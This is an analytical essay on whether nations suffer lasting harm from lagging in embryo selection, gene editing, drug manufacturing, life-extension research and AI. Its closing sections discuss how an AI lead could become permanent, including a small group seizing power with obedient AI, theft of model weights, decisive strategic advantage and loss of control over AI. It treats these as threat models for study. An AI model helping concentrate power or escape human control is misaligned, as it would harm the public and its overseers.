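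This also limits what a country would lose by waiting. If one country starts now and another starts ten years later, and both end up using selection equally well, the gap between their workforces would never exceed that 0.16 points. Even if each extra point raised national income by 5%, a generous assumption, the delay would make the late country less than 1% poorer. By the 2050s, AI may also be doing much of the work that a government would want more intelligent citizens to do.

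A much larger advantage would require a different technology, one that makes eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells. Scientists have done this in mice, and some of the offspring were healthy. If it worked in people, a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos without the difficulty of collecting eggs. Shulman and Bostrom thought the technology could greatly amplify the effects of embryo selection, and Drexel calls the combination "eugenics by other means".

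If half of all parents chose the best of a hundred embryos using the 18% score, the average IQ of each year's children would rise by about 5.6 points. A country that started ten years late would be up to about 1.3 points behind. If each point adds 5% to income, that gap is worth about three years of ordinary economic growth. The loss would be serious but temporary, and a government would have decades of warning. Refusing embryo selection for several generations would be more dangerous, because other countries' gains could accumulate as selected children had selected children of their own.

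### Editing embryos in 2026

Heritable editing is further from use than selection. American law has in effect forbidden it since December 2015, when Congress first barred regulators from considering applications to create children from edited embryos. Britain prohibits it too, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues surveyed the world's policies and found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing and none expressly allowed it. So no country would currently fall behind a rival just by keeping its ban.

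The science is advancing, however. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes research in which scientists edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Editing that early could help with one of the main safety problems, because an editor that acts later may change some of the child's cells and miss others.

Another problem is that the original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA, sometimes in the wrong place. Even when the cut is in the right place, the cell may repair it badly and lose a large piece of a chromosome. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* features a Cambridge laboratory that uses base editing, which changes a single letter of the DNA without cutting both strands. This should avoid many of the worst errors. But nobody can know whether edited children will be healthy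 at 50 until some have reached that age, and any mistake could pass to their descendants.

The medical case for taking that risk is narrow. Gene-editing treatments already help patients with some inherited diseases, but they can still pass the mutation to their children. Most of these patients could avoid this by choosing an unaffected embryo, so only the few couples who cannot produce one would need embryo editing. Stein reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) that the New York company Origin Genomics still hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

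Editing the cells of adults is legal and less risky, and Drexel thinks it may eventually offer enhancement as well as treatment. It would also avoid the twenty-year wait. But a country that had refused it could later change its mind and treat its existing workers immediately. Also, nobody yet knows how to make an adult more intelligent this way.

### Treatment abroad

A national ban on a genetic treatment does not stop citizens from getting it abroad. The United States prohibits three-person IVF, in which a child gets a small amount of DNA from a second woman so that the mother does not pass on certain diseases. But clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreigners, according to a recent investigation by the medical news site STAT, cited by the Center for Genetics and Society.

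Embryo selection would suit this kind of travel even better. The parents need to go abroad only for the treatment, and the child can grow up at home. The clinic needs no special expertise, because a lab can send an embryo's genetic data to a company in another country. If a government banned selection and the benefits became obvious, its richer citizens would probably get around the ban first. The country would then fall behind more slowly, but families that could afford selection would pass its advantages on to their descendants. Travel would help much less if a rival country paid for selection in half of all births.

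### The race in drugs and manufacturing

The industrial race is a more credible source of harm, because it is already under way and its effects don't take a generation to arrive. Thomas Bollyky of the Council on Foreign Relations told Congress in July 2026 that China's share of new clinical trials had risen from 1% in 2009 to about 30% in 2024 (*Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*). Early trials there are three to five times faster than in the United States and cost a third to a half as much. The biotechnology commission projects that by 2040 about a third of the drugs approved in America will come from China.

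A survey reported in Reuters' *China closing in but US leads in biotech quality and commercial reach* (2026) found that China led in clinical development and supply chains, while the United States led in quality and in selling its products around the world.

American patients may even gain from China's rise, because cheaper and faster trials should mean more new drugs. The American economy would lose some profits and skilled jobs, and the losses could be substantial. But American and Chinese companies would share the gains from many of the drugs that Chinese firms license abroad.

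Dependence on Chinese factories is more worrying. In 2024 an industry group found that 79% of the American drug companies it surveyed used Chinese contractors for at least part of their manufacturing. The companies might be able to manage without these contractors, but Bollyky warns that American companies cannot quickly replace the know-how their contractors have built up. In an epidemic, a country that had lost too much of its own manufacturing capacity might struggle to make enough medicine, even if nobody was trying to hurt it.

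America's dependence on China varies widely from drug to drug. Between 2014 and 2022, China never supplied more than 28% of America's imports of active drug ingredients. Yet it now provides 92% of the key ingredients for amoxicillin, a common antibiotic. As recently as 2008, the United States made almost all of its own amoxicillin.

Amoxicillin is a form of penicillin, which Americans worked out how to mass-produce in the 1940s. They became dependent on China because Chinese factories made an old drug more cheaply, not because they fell behind in science. Winning a race to invent new drugs would not have prevented this, and would not reverse it now. Stockpiles, spare factories and suppliers in friendly countries would help more.

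The advantage in clinical trials, unlike skill in manufacturing, comes largely from policy. China cut the approval time for a first trial from years to weeks, and Bollyky thinks the United States could speed up its own trials by borrowing practices from Australia and Norway, neither of which is known for lax safety standards. But part of China's speed may come from weaker protection for patients. American regulators are poorly placed to judge this, because only 20 of the 2,732 eligible clinical research inspections they carried out between 2016 and 2023 were in China.

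The United States may have caused some of the damage to its own position. Respondents to the survey that Reuters reported rated cuts in American research funding as a bigger threat than Chinese competition. The two divisions of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that review most new medicines had also lost 16% to 18% of their staff since late 2024. This is much better evidence that government strategy matters than anything in the warnings about edited children.

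In November 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives proposed a tougher response. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee Releases Prescription America* (2026) lists 12 recommendations, including more support for basic research, faster American trials, and restrictions on the use of Chinese trial data in FDA drug approval decisions. These are only proposals so far, according to IANS's *US House panel seeks curbs on Chinese drug-trial data* (2026).

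A ban on data from military hospitals or from places that the FDA cannot inspect is easy to defend. Broader restrictions could harm American patients in the same way the committee fears China will. If companies had to repeat sound Chinese trials in the United States, some drugs would arrive years later, and small firms might never bring theirs to America. ChinaFile's *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm* (2022) made a similar objection to earlier proposals, arguing that biotechnology depends more than other advanced industries on collaboration across borders, especially between the United States and China.

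## Would falling behind in life extension harm a country?

Supporters of life extension hope to treat ageing itself, so that cancer, heart disease and dementia all arrive later. No country can be far behind in this yet, because nobody has shown that any drug does this in people. *Translating Geroscience Into Clinical Practice* (Pinnelli, Surendra Babu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the leading candidates and found no definitive evidence that any lengthens the lives of healthy people. The evidence for exercise, a good diet, regular sleep and not smoking is much stronger.

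### Treatments in human trials

Rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients to suppress the immune system, is one of the strongest candidates. It makes mice live longer, and in small trials similar drugs improved older people's response to flu vaccine. But among inactive adults who were starting to exercise, those given rapamycin managed fewer chair stands than those given a placebo. Trials of whether it extends healthy life are mostly just starting, according to *Bench to bedside*, a 2026 review. An estimated 18,000 or more people already take it on private prescriptions.

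Metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, looks less promising than it used to. Live Well News' *Lifestyle cut chronic disease. Metformin did not* (2026) reports on a follow-up of 1,173 people about two decades after they took part in an American diabetes-prevention trial. Those who had followed a diet and exercise programme had accumulated less illness, but those who had taken metformin did no better than the placebo group. TAME, a trial designed to test metformin against ageing, is still unfunded and has not begun enrolling, according to *Silencing without clearing*.

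Other drugs, called senolytics, are meant to kill damaged cells that have stopped dividing and inflame the tissue around them. Griffin (2026), in *The Best of 2026, the deep dive*, describes a trial in 31 people with scarred livers. The scarring improved in 47% of those who took senolytics and 7% of those who took a placebo, which probably means eight of 17 people and one of 14.

The most ambitious approach is to reset cells to a younger state. In June 2026 the Boston company Life Biosciences tried this in a person for the first time, using a virus to carry three genes into the eye of a patient with glaucoma, according to Scientific American's *World-first*. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reported that by October the company had treated three people, two of whom showed early signs of better vision. The trial has no control group, and the company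 is not yet trying to rejuvenate the whole body.

It would take decades to find out whether a drug makes healthy volunteers live longer, so researchers also use "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from molecules in the body. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, made patients look younger on six of these clocks. But it may simply have treated their disease, as Garth (2026) points out in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*. Because it is hard to prove that a treatment works, a country could gain only so much by being first. Its rivals would have years to read the early results and start work on their own versions.

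### National programmes

Russia has announced a programme with a budget of more than 2 trillion rubles ($26.4 billion), according to The Moscow Times (2026). Meduza's *Who wants to live forever?* (2024) reports that President Vladimir Putin called for it in early 2024 and that officials forecast it would "save 175,000 lives" by 2030. Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova expects that between 2028 and 2030 it will produce medicines that rejuvenate ageing cells, according to Interfax's *Russian scientists plan to start using medications to rejuvenate aging cells* (2025). That date looks very optimistic, given how early the human trials are.

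The Russian budget is also a poor measure of spending on ageing. GxP News' *The government held its first meeting* (2025) lists drugs for cancer, heart attacks, diabetes and lung disease among the work the project supports. Research grants are much smaller. One 2025 grant for work on cell renewal and healthy longevity came from a scheme that pays up to 30 million rubles ($357,000), according to The Moscow Times (2025).

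Saudi Arabia created the Hevolution Foundation to fund research on ageing and said it could spend up to $1 billion a year. By early 2025 the foundation had committed about $400 million, much of it to laboratories in the United States and other countries. Those laboratories publish their results, so other countries may benefit from the money as much as Saudi Arabia does.

The US National Institute on Aging had a budget of about $4.5 billion in 2024, but most of it went to research on Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. ARPA-H, a federal agency that backs risky health research, is funding a $38 million trial of rapamycin and two diabetes drugs in 726 people aged 60 to 65. The Russian project's headline budget would pay for nearly 700 such trials.

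In September 2025 a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Putin and Xi Jinping talking about longevity. Putin's interpreter spoke of repeated organ transplants, and Xi replied that some people expected humans to live to 150 this century. Chinese state television then withdrew permission to use the footage, and Reuters deleted it, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025). The exchange is very weak evidence of a race, because the two men, both 72, were making conversation and neither announced a programme or a budget. Putin had called for Russia's project more than a year earlier.

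### What is slower ageing worth?

The best-known estimate of what a country could gain from life extension comes from *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021). It estimates that slowing ageing enough to raise American life expectancy by one year would be worth $37.6 trillion, and that raising it by ten years would be worth $366.8 trillion.

These figures are based on the "value of a statistical life", which governments use to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,150 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $11.5 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life. Scott and colleagues used this value for adults of working age. They calculated what slower ageing would be worth to people of each age, then added up the amounts for everyone alive in 2017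 and future generations.

Slowing ageing is worth more than only delaying death, because it also keeps people healthier. For a 60-year-old, an extra year of life expectancy is worth about $258,000 if health declines at the usual rate, and $378,500 if ageing slows.

Most of this value is not income for the country. A retired teacher who spends five more healthy years gardening gains a great deal but adds almost nothing to national output or tax revenue. In *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, Scott, Ashwin and colleagues valued an extra year of life expectancy at about 4% to 5% of GDP a year in a range of countries. They were comparing the value of better health with the size of the economy, not predicting that the economy would grow by that much.

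David Sinclair, who worked on both estimates, co-founded Life Biosciences and so has an interest in the field's success. The totals are large mainly because the estimates use a high value for a statistical life, similar to the values American agencies use. The 2021 paper's estimates for particular drugs are less reliable. Based on a study of diabetic men, it estimated that starting metformin at 75 would add about three years to life expectancy. That looks far too high now that metformin has done no better than a placebo at preventing chronic illness.

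### Workers and pensions

Longer lives would strengthen an economy only if people also worked longer. The European Union is already heading from four working-age people for each person over 65 to two, according to *Sustainable and Active Program*. A treatment that added ten years of life would lower that ratio further if nobody retired later.

Suppose the number of births stays constant, everyone starts work at 20 and dies at 80, and all workers produce the same amount. The table shows what happens once the whole population has adjusted to living until 90.

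| Age at death | Retirement age | Workers per pensioner | Total output | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65 | 3.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 | 65 | 1.8 | 100 | 89 |
| 90 | 72.5 | 3.0 | 117 | 104 |

To keep three workers for each pensioner, people would have to work for three-quarters of their extra years. Even then, output per person would rise by only 4%. Total output would rise by 17%, which could matter to a government that worries about its military budget. But these gains would take decades, because people have to live the extra years first, so a country that got the treatment ten years late would trail by less than these amounts. Its pension rules might matter more than the delay, and changing them can be unpopular. In 2023 more than a million people protested on a single day against France's plan to raise its retirement age from 62 to 64.

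Treatments for ageing could also help people below retirement age to work. More than 2.6 million working-age people in Britain are outside the labour market because of long-term illness, at a cost of about £150 billion a year, according to *The longevity dividend*. That is roughly 5% of British output. But many of these people have depression or back pain, which a drug against ageing might do little to cure, so the gain would probably be much smaller.

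### South Africa's delay in providing HIV drugs

A country can import or copy a medicine invented elsewhere, so its main loss from being late is the harm to patients while they wait. South Africa's experience with HIV shows how large that harm can be.

From 1996, combinations of antiretroviral drugs turned HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one in rich countries. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, said that the antiretroviral AZT was dangerously toxic, and he later questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. His health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, promoted garlic and beetroot as treatments. In 2000 the manufacturer of nevirapine, which helps stop mothers passing HIV to their babies at birth, offered the drug to poor countries free for five years. South Africa limited it to a few pilot sites until the Constitutional Court ordered wider use in 2002. The government approved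 a national treatment plan only in late 2003.

Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated the cost of this delay in 2008. They compared the number of people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the government could reasonably have reached. They assumed that it could have treated 5% of the people who needed drugs in 2000, rising to 50% in 2005. In fact it reached about 23% in 2005. They then multiplied the shortfall by the years of life that the drugs would have added. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* gives their results:

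| Group | People affected | Years of life lost | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who went without treatment | more than 330,000 deaths | 2.2 million | about 7 years |
| Babies born with HIV | 35,000 infections | 1.6 million | about 46 years |

The total of 3.8 million years depends heavily on how much treatment was feasible. South Africa had far more patients than its neighbours, and the drugs were very expensive in 2000. But the assumption of 50% was not especially demanding, since Botswana reached 85% by 2005 and Namibia 71%. Nicoli Nattrass, an economist at the University of Cape Town, compared the whole country with the Western Cape, a province that provided the drugs despite the national government. She estimated that matching the province's pace would have prevented about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007. Both comparisons suggest that the government's decisions were the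 cause, because similar places with access to the same drugs did much better.

HIV mostly kills adults of working age, so the delay should have hurt the economy too. *Economic Returns to Investment in AIDS Treatment* estimates that the economic benefits of treatment in poor and middle-income countries are about 240% of its cost, or between 81% and 287% under other assumptions. Yet South Africa's economy grew by about 5% a year between 2005 and 2007. High mineral prices may have hidden some of the damage, but it is hard to argue that the country lost its international standing because of the delay.

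After Mbeki left office in 2008, South Africa built the world's largest HIV treatment programme. Its life expectancy rose from about 54 in 2005 to about 65 in 2019. The country could catch up because the drugs already existed and had become cheap.

People could lose a similar number of years of life to a delay in life extension even if the treatment were much less dramatic. In a country of 50 million people, about 500,000 might die each year. If the treatment would have given each of them one more year, the country would lose up to five million years of life over a ten-year delay. The real figure would be lower, because many of them would have been too old or too ill to benefit fully.

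### What could make the gap last?

Medicine has often spread to poor countries more successfully than other technologies. Life expectancy in India is now higher than it was in the United States in 1950, although the average Indian is still poorer than the average American was then. Vaccines and antibiotics are cheap, and people can benefit from them without reliable electricity or skilled managers at work.

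High prices can delay this spread, but usually not forever. HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 per patient a year in 2000, but in early 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered generic versions for $350. Patents expire after about 20 years, and governments can sometimes let local companies copy a drug sooner. Metformin and rapamycin are already out of patent, so if either turned out to slow ageing, even fairly poor countries could afford it.

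Gene therapies would be harder to provide. Luxturna, which treats an inherited form of blindness, cost $850,000 for both eyes when it went on sale in the United States. At that price, treating a million people would cost $850 billion. Prices would probably fall if millions of people needed the treatment. But a copycat manufacturer would still have to produce the virus that carries the genes, which is much harder than making a pill.

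A government would also struggle to keep a simple drug from its rivals by refusing to sell it, because chemists can work out what is in a pill. Complex treatments give the leader more time. The first mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 came into use in December 2020, but China, despite its large drug industry, approved one of its own only in March 2023. It had older types of vaccine in the meantime. Poor countries had less choice, since rich countries had bought much of the early supply. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine.

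The most lasting gaps would probably come from treatments that need well-equipped hospitals and trained staff. Kidney dialysis has kept people alive since the 1960s, but a 2015 study in The Lancet estimated that at least 2.3 million people may have died in 2010 because they could not get dialysis or a transplant. Most of them lived in poor countries. A rich country that had banned a treatment for ageing would already have the hospitals and could send its doctors abroad to learn the procedure once it lifted the ban.

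## Could a country's lead in AI become permanent?

The people of a country that gets a drug late may lose millions of years of life, but having the drug doesn't help the country's rivals invent the next one. AI might be different, because it can do research, including research on AI itself. A country with better AI could use it to improve its AI faster than others can and pull further ahead.

AI could also add to the labour force. A country whose machines did nearly all the work could keep building more of them without waiting for its population to grow, as in ChatGDP's model.

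In most of the historical cases, leaders improved their technology slowly enough for capable followers to copy it. A lead in AI could last much longer if these two feedback loops improved the leader's AI faster than followers could copy it.

### How a lead could grow

Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, applied this idea to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls his conclusions tentative.

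Economies have recently grown at a roughly constant rate, doubling about every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times as big as the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as big in a century. Davidson thinks that after AGI, growth would speed up as an economy got bigger, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers, who would produce more output to spend. In his simplest version, an economy twice the size grows twice as fast. Output then follows

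Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the time since then, and k sets how strongly size raises growth.

Suppose k is 0.01, t is in years, and country A starts with an output of 2 and country B with 1. After 40 years, A's output is 2 / (1 − 0.8), or 10, and B's is 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67.

| Year | A's output | B's output | Ratio | A's growth rate | B's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
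| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% | 2% |

The formula must stop applying before year 50, when it would make A's output infinite. Davidson expects growth to end when technology reaches its physical limits. If A stopped at an output of 100, B would reach that level in year 99, 50 years after A. So the formula alone gives A an enormous lead but not a permanent one. B never becomes poorer in absolute terms, and its output nearly doubles while A pulls ahead.

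In ChatGDP's model, poor countries fall behind because they start late. Here A and B start at the same time, and A pulls ahead only because it is bigger.

Bigger countries have not generally grown faster than smaller ones. Denmark, for example, can buy foreign machines and use foreign inventions, so its growth does not depend on how much it produces. Davidson discusses this in the first two of four objections to his own argument.

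### Trade and foreign suppliers

If countries trade freely, the relevant size is that of their whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need to produce more than half of world output to leave everyone else behind.

Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (He presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3.) China might pass half instead if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce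 more than half.

The British comparison is better evidence that a country could gain a large share temporarily than that it could keep one permanently, because other countries industrialised and Britain's share fell again. The comparison may not hold for AI, though, because AI systems might be able to design their own successors, which Britain's machines could not do.

The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and building an American replacement would mean repeating decades of work. Davidson accepts that cutting off trade would be expensive. He imagines a leader with more than half of world output ending trade with everyone else, causing output everywhere to fall to a third of its former level. The leader would still produce more than half of the world's output, and if its economy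 then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also separate gradually, or threaten to stop trading unless it got terms that preserved its lead.

This works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world has 40% and loses half. The leader then has no advantage, because both sides have the same output. A bloc that already contains most of the important suppliers would be in a much better position than a single country. According to research by the institute Epoch AI, cited by Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, disruption to the chip supply chain would currently threaten China more than the United States.

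### Copying

Davidson finds the third objection, copying, the most convincing, since latecomers such as Japan and China grew quickly by borrowing technology. AI has been easy to copy so far. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. If a company sells access to a better model, competitors can also train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Foreign engineers can take apart robots and chips to learn how to copy them.

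The leader's own companies would spread its technology to make money. An American company with superintelligent AI would have plenty of intellectual labour to sell, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. The company would earn the most by combining its AI with them. Davidson's example is an AI that tells German workers how to make advanced robots in existing German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for the business, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit.

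To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales, making the country poorer for a while to increase its share of world output later. Davidson doubts that the government is coordinated enough to do so, and thinks many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. He sees two ways the sales could be blocked anyway. A small group that had seized power could use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, and then block the sales. Or the United States and its allies could keep AGI from authoritarian countries, extending their export controls on chips.

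Davidson probably overestimates how much government coercion a leading country would need to protect its research methods. In November 2026, Anthropic chose to remove most of the important evidence from an outside evaluation of its progress because publishing it might help other developers. AI companies already want to sell their models while hiding how they make them, so research methods could stay secret even if the products spread everywhere.

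### Would the winning bloc hold together?

The last objection is that outgrowing others would set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people each control an equal share of the world economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, since a group of democracies would have no similar reason to expel half its members. A single country would be at even less risk of splitting, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. This objection therefore weakens the case for a loose alliance more than the case for one country. The trade objection is a bigger problem for a single country, because an alliance can reach half of world output much more easily.

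After considering all four objections, Davidson thinks the leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. He doesn't know whether it would make that effort.

### Could a fast lead outrun copying?

Critics of the copying objection say it assumes followers would have time to copy. Spies, defectors and engineers who take products apart work at human speed. If AI made the leader's technology advance at 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at the normal pace.

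Leaks might also become rarer. Klaus Fuchs could give the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb because the Americans needed hundreds of physicists to design it. If AI systems did the research inside a data centre, few people might understand the important secrets, and a rival could not recruit the AI systems. The leader could also use its better AI to defend its networks.

How much this matters depends on what AI the followers have. Suppose that without AI, German engineers would need two years to copy an American robot, and that the United States, using AI, would make 200 years' worth of ordinary progress in that time. If Germany's AI made its engineers ten times faster, they would finish in about ten weeks, and the robot would be 20 years out of date. If they could buy AI as good as the leader's, they would finish in about a week and be only two years behind, much as they might be today.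 So the reply is strong if the leader keeps its best AI at home, but weak if the leader sells that AI to Germany.

Nobody knows whether technology could advance 100 times faster. AI may be able to design a new robot in an afternoon, but someone still has to ship the parts, build the factory and find out whether the robot breaks. These delays would slow the leader as well as its followers.

Davidson's discussion of whether a single company could outgrow the world shows how much the speed of physical production matters. He imagines a company with $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and a nine-month lead over its rivals in AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion by the end of those nine months and overtake the rest of the world. If it doubled once a year, it would reach only about $1.7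 trillion. Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, but he now thinks faster growth is more plausible.

### Resources in space

If a leading country reached the limits of technology, others would eventually catch up unless it had taken something they could not replace. Davidson suggests that this could be the solar system's energy. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would have far more energy than all the others combined.

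A country could turn a temporary lead in AI into a permanent lead in resources. Suppose AI has given it 90% of world output, and it claims 90% of the energy and materials in space. If its rivals later learn everything it knows, it will still have nine times their combined resources. Davidson is less sure whether a country with 60% of output could claim more than 90% of the resources in space, which would require a strong advantage from arriving first.

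The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it would do little to stop a country powerful enough to ignore it. Rivals would also have good reason to attack before the claims became secure, a possibility Davidson deliberately leaves out. The argument relies on several large steps, including robots that can reproduce themselves far from Earth. It is still one of the few clear accounts of how a lead in AI could become permanent rather than just long-lasting.

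### Decisive strategic advantage

A country could be much richer than its rivals without having what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. The United States produced a far larger share of world output than the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, but it could not dictate to a country that could destroy its cities. A leader seeking a decisive advantage through military power would need to defeat or disarm its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. Davidson's economic route would take longer but would not require attacking anyone.

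In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain such an advantage. AI may improve through many small steps, none of them decisive, whereas people who expect the advantage often imagine a threshold beyond which an AI's owner can defeat everyone below. In the paper's illustration, AI at level 30 might defeat a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then need to be far ahead, not just first.

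They give several reasons why a leader may struggle to get that far ahead. More computing power and data may bring smaller and smaller gains, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A leader would also need large numbers of weapons, such as drones, to turn better AI into military strength, and progress in robotics has been slow.

A rival could also steal the leader's model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copied them would have the finished product at once. One widely used security scale has five levels, and only the highest protects against the best-funded state hackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that people generally put AI companies at level two or three, and that reaching four or five would take longer than a few months. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model and the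 skill to improve it. As a last resort, a frightened rival could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

These are good reasons to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive at today's pace, but they become weaker if AI research accelerates. Suppose AI now advances one level every six months, so a rival six months behind trails by one level. If research sped up until each level took two weeks, the same six-month delay would put the rival 13 levels behind. A stolen model would also be out of date within weeks, so a rival relying on theft would have to steal repeatedly.

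Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and if they did, no country would have a decisive advantage. That may be a strong argument against racing, but a country that had fallen behind would still suffer from the loss of control, without having had any say in it.

### How far is China behind the United States?

The latest measures of the gap between American and Chinese AI differ widely. Bloomberg Intelligence found a record-low gap in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave an even smaller one in October. But in July, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability* (Shen, 2026) reported a much larger gap on a British and American government test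 of hacking ability. In December, the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng also described a large gap in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?", 2026), using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines many tests.

| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison | June 2026 | Chinese models 6% behind, down from 9% in May |
| Government test of hacking ability | July 2026 | Kimi K3 scored 32.2%; top American models averaged 76.2% |
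| China Daily's figure | October 2026 | Chinese models about 3% behind |
| Artificial Analysis index | December 2026 | Best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47; Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 |

On the December index, the best Chinese model was 28% behind the best American one and ranked 12th. Artificial Analysis had revised the index in late October, adding harder reasoning, scientific research, realistic software engineering and more questions that are not public, so the low rank doesn't mean that China's position collapsed in two months. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version.

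The percentage gap between two models' scores depends heavily on how hard the test is. If both can answer nearly every question, their scores will be close even if one is much more capable. Developers can also train models for public tests. So the new index is probably a better guide than the old one to how well models do difficult work. Qi thinks it may have exposed a gap that older tests missed.

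Estimates in months are easier to compare, though they vary too. A report from the software organisation Mozilla put openly available Chinese models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months. Together with the estimate of at least several months that Anthropic cited in May, these figures suggest China is between four and nine months behind. The gap may well have widened in the second half of 2026, but the change of test makes it hard to tell by how much.

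Qi attributes China's earlier progress to efficient design and training, which let its companies get more out of fewer chips. He also mentions distillation, which American companies are now trying to prevent. But he suspects that American companies' use of AI to improve AI may matter even more.

### How fast is AI improving?

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, measures progress with "time horizons". It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

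At that rate, a country nine months behind would be two and a half doublings behind, so its best model would handle tasks less than a fifth as long as the leader's. If the doubling time were twice as long, its best model would handle tasks about 40% as long. A short delay can therefore mean a large gap in ability when the leading models are improving quickly.

The results are less impressive for work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI on code and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but nobody can quickly check whether it has chosen a good research direction. If choosing well is essential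 to AI research, this weakness could limit how much AI speeds up that research.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR looked for a speed-up directly in its other November study. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

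The published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that the earlier figures understated Anthropic's progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies.

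METR guessed that AI's own help caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), and METR found no obvious obstacle to more of it over the next year. Outsiders will find the guess hard to check because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

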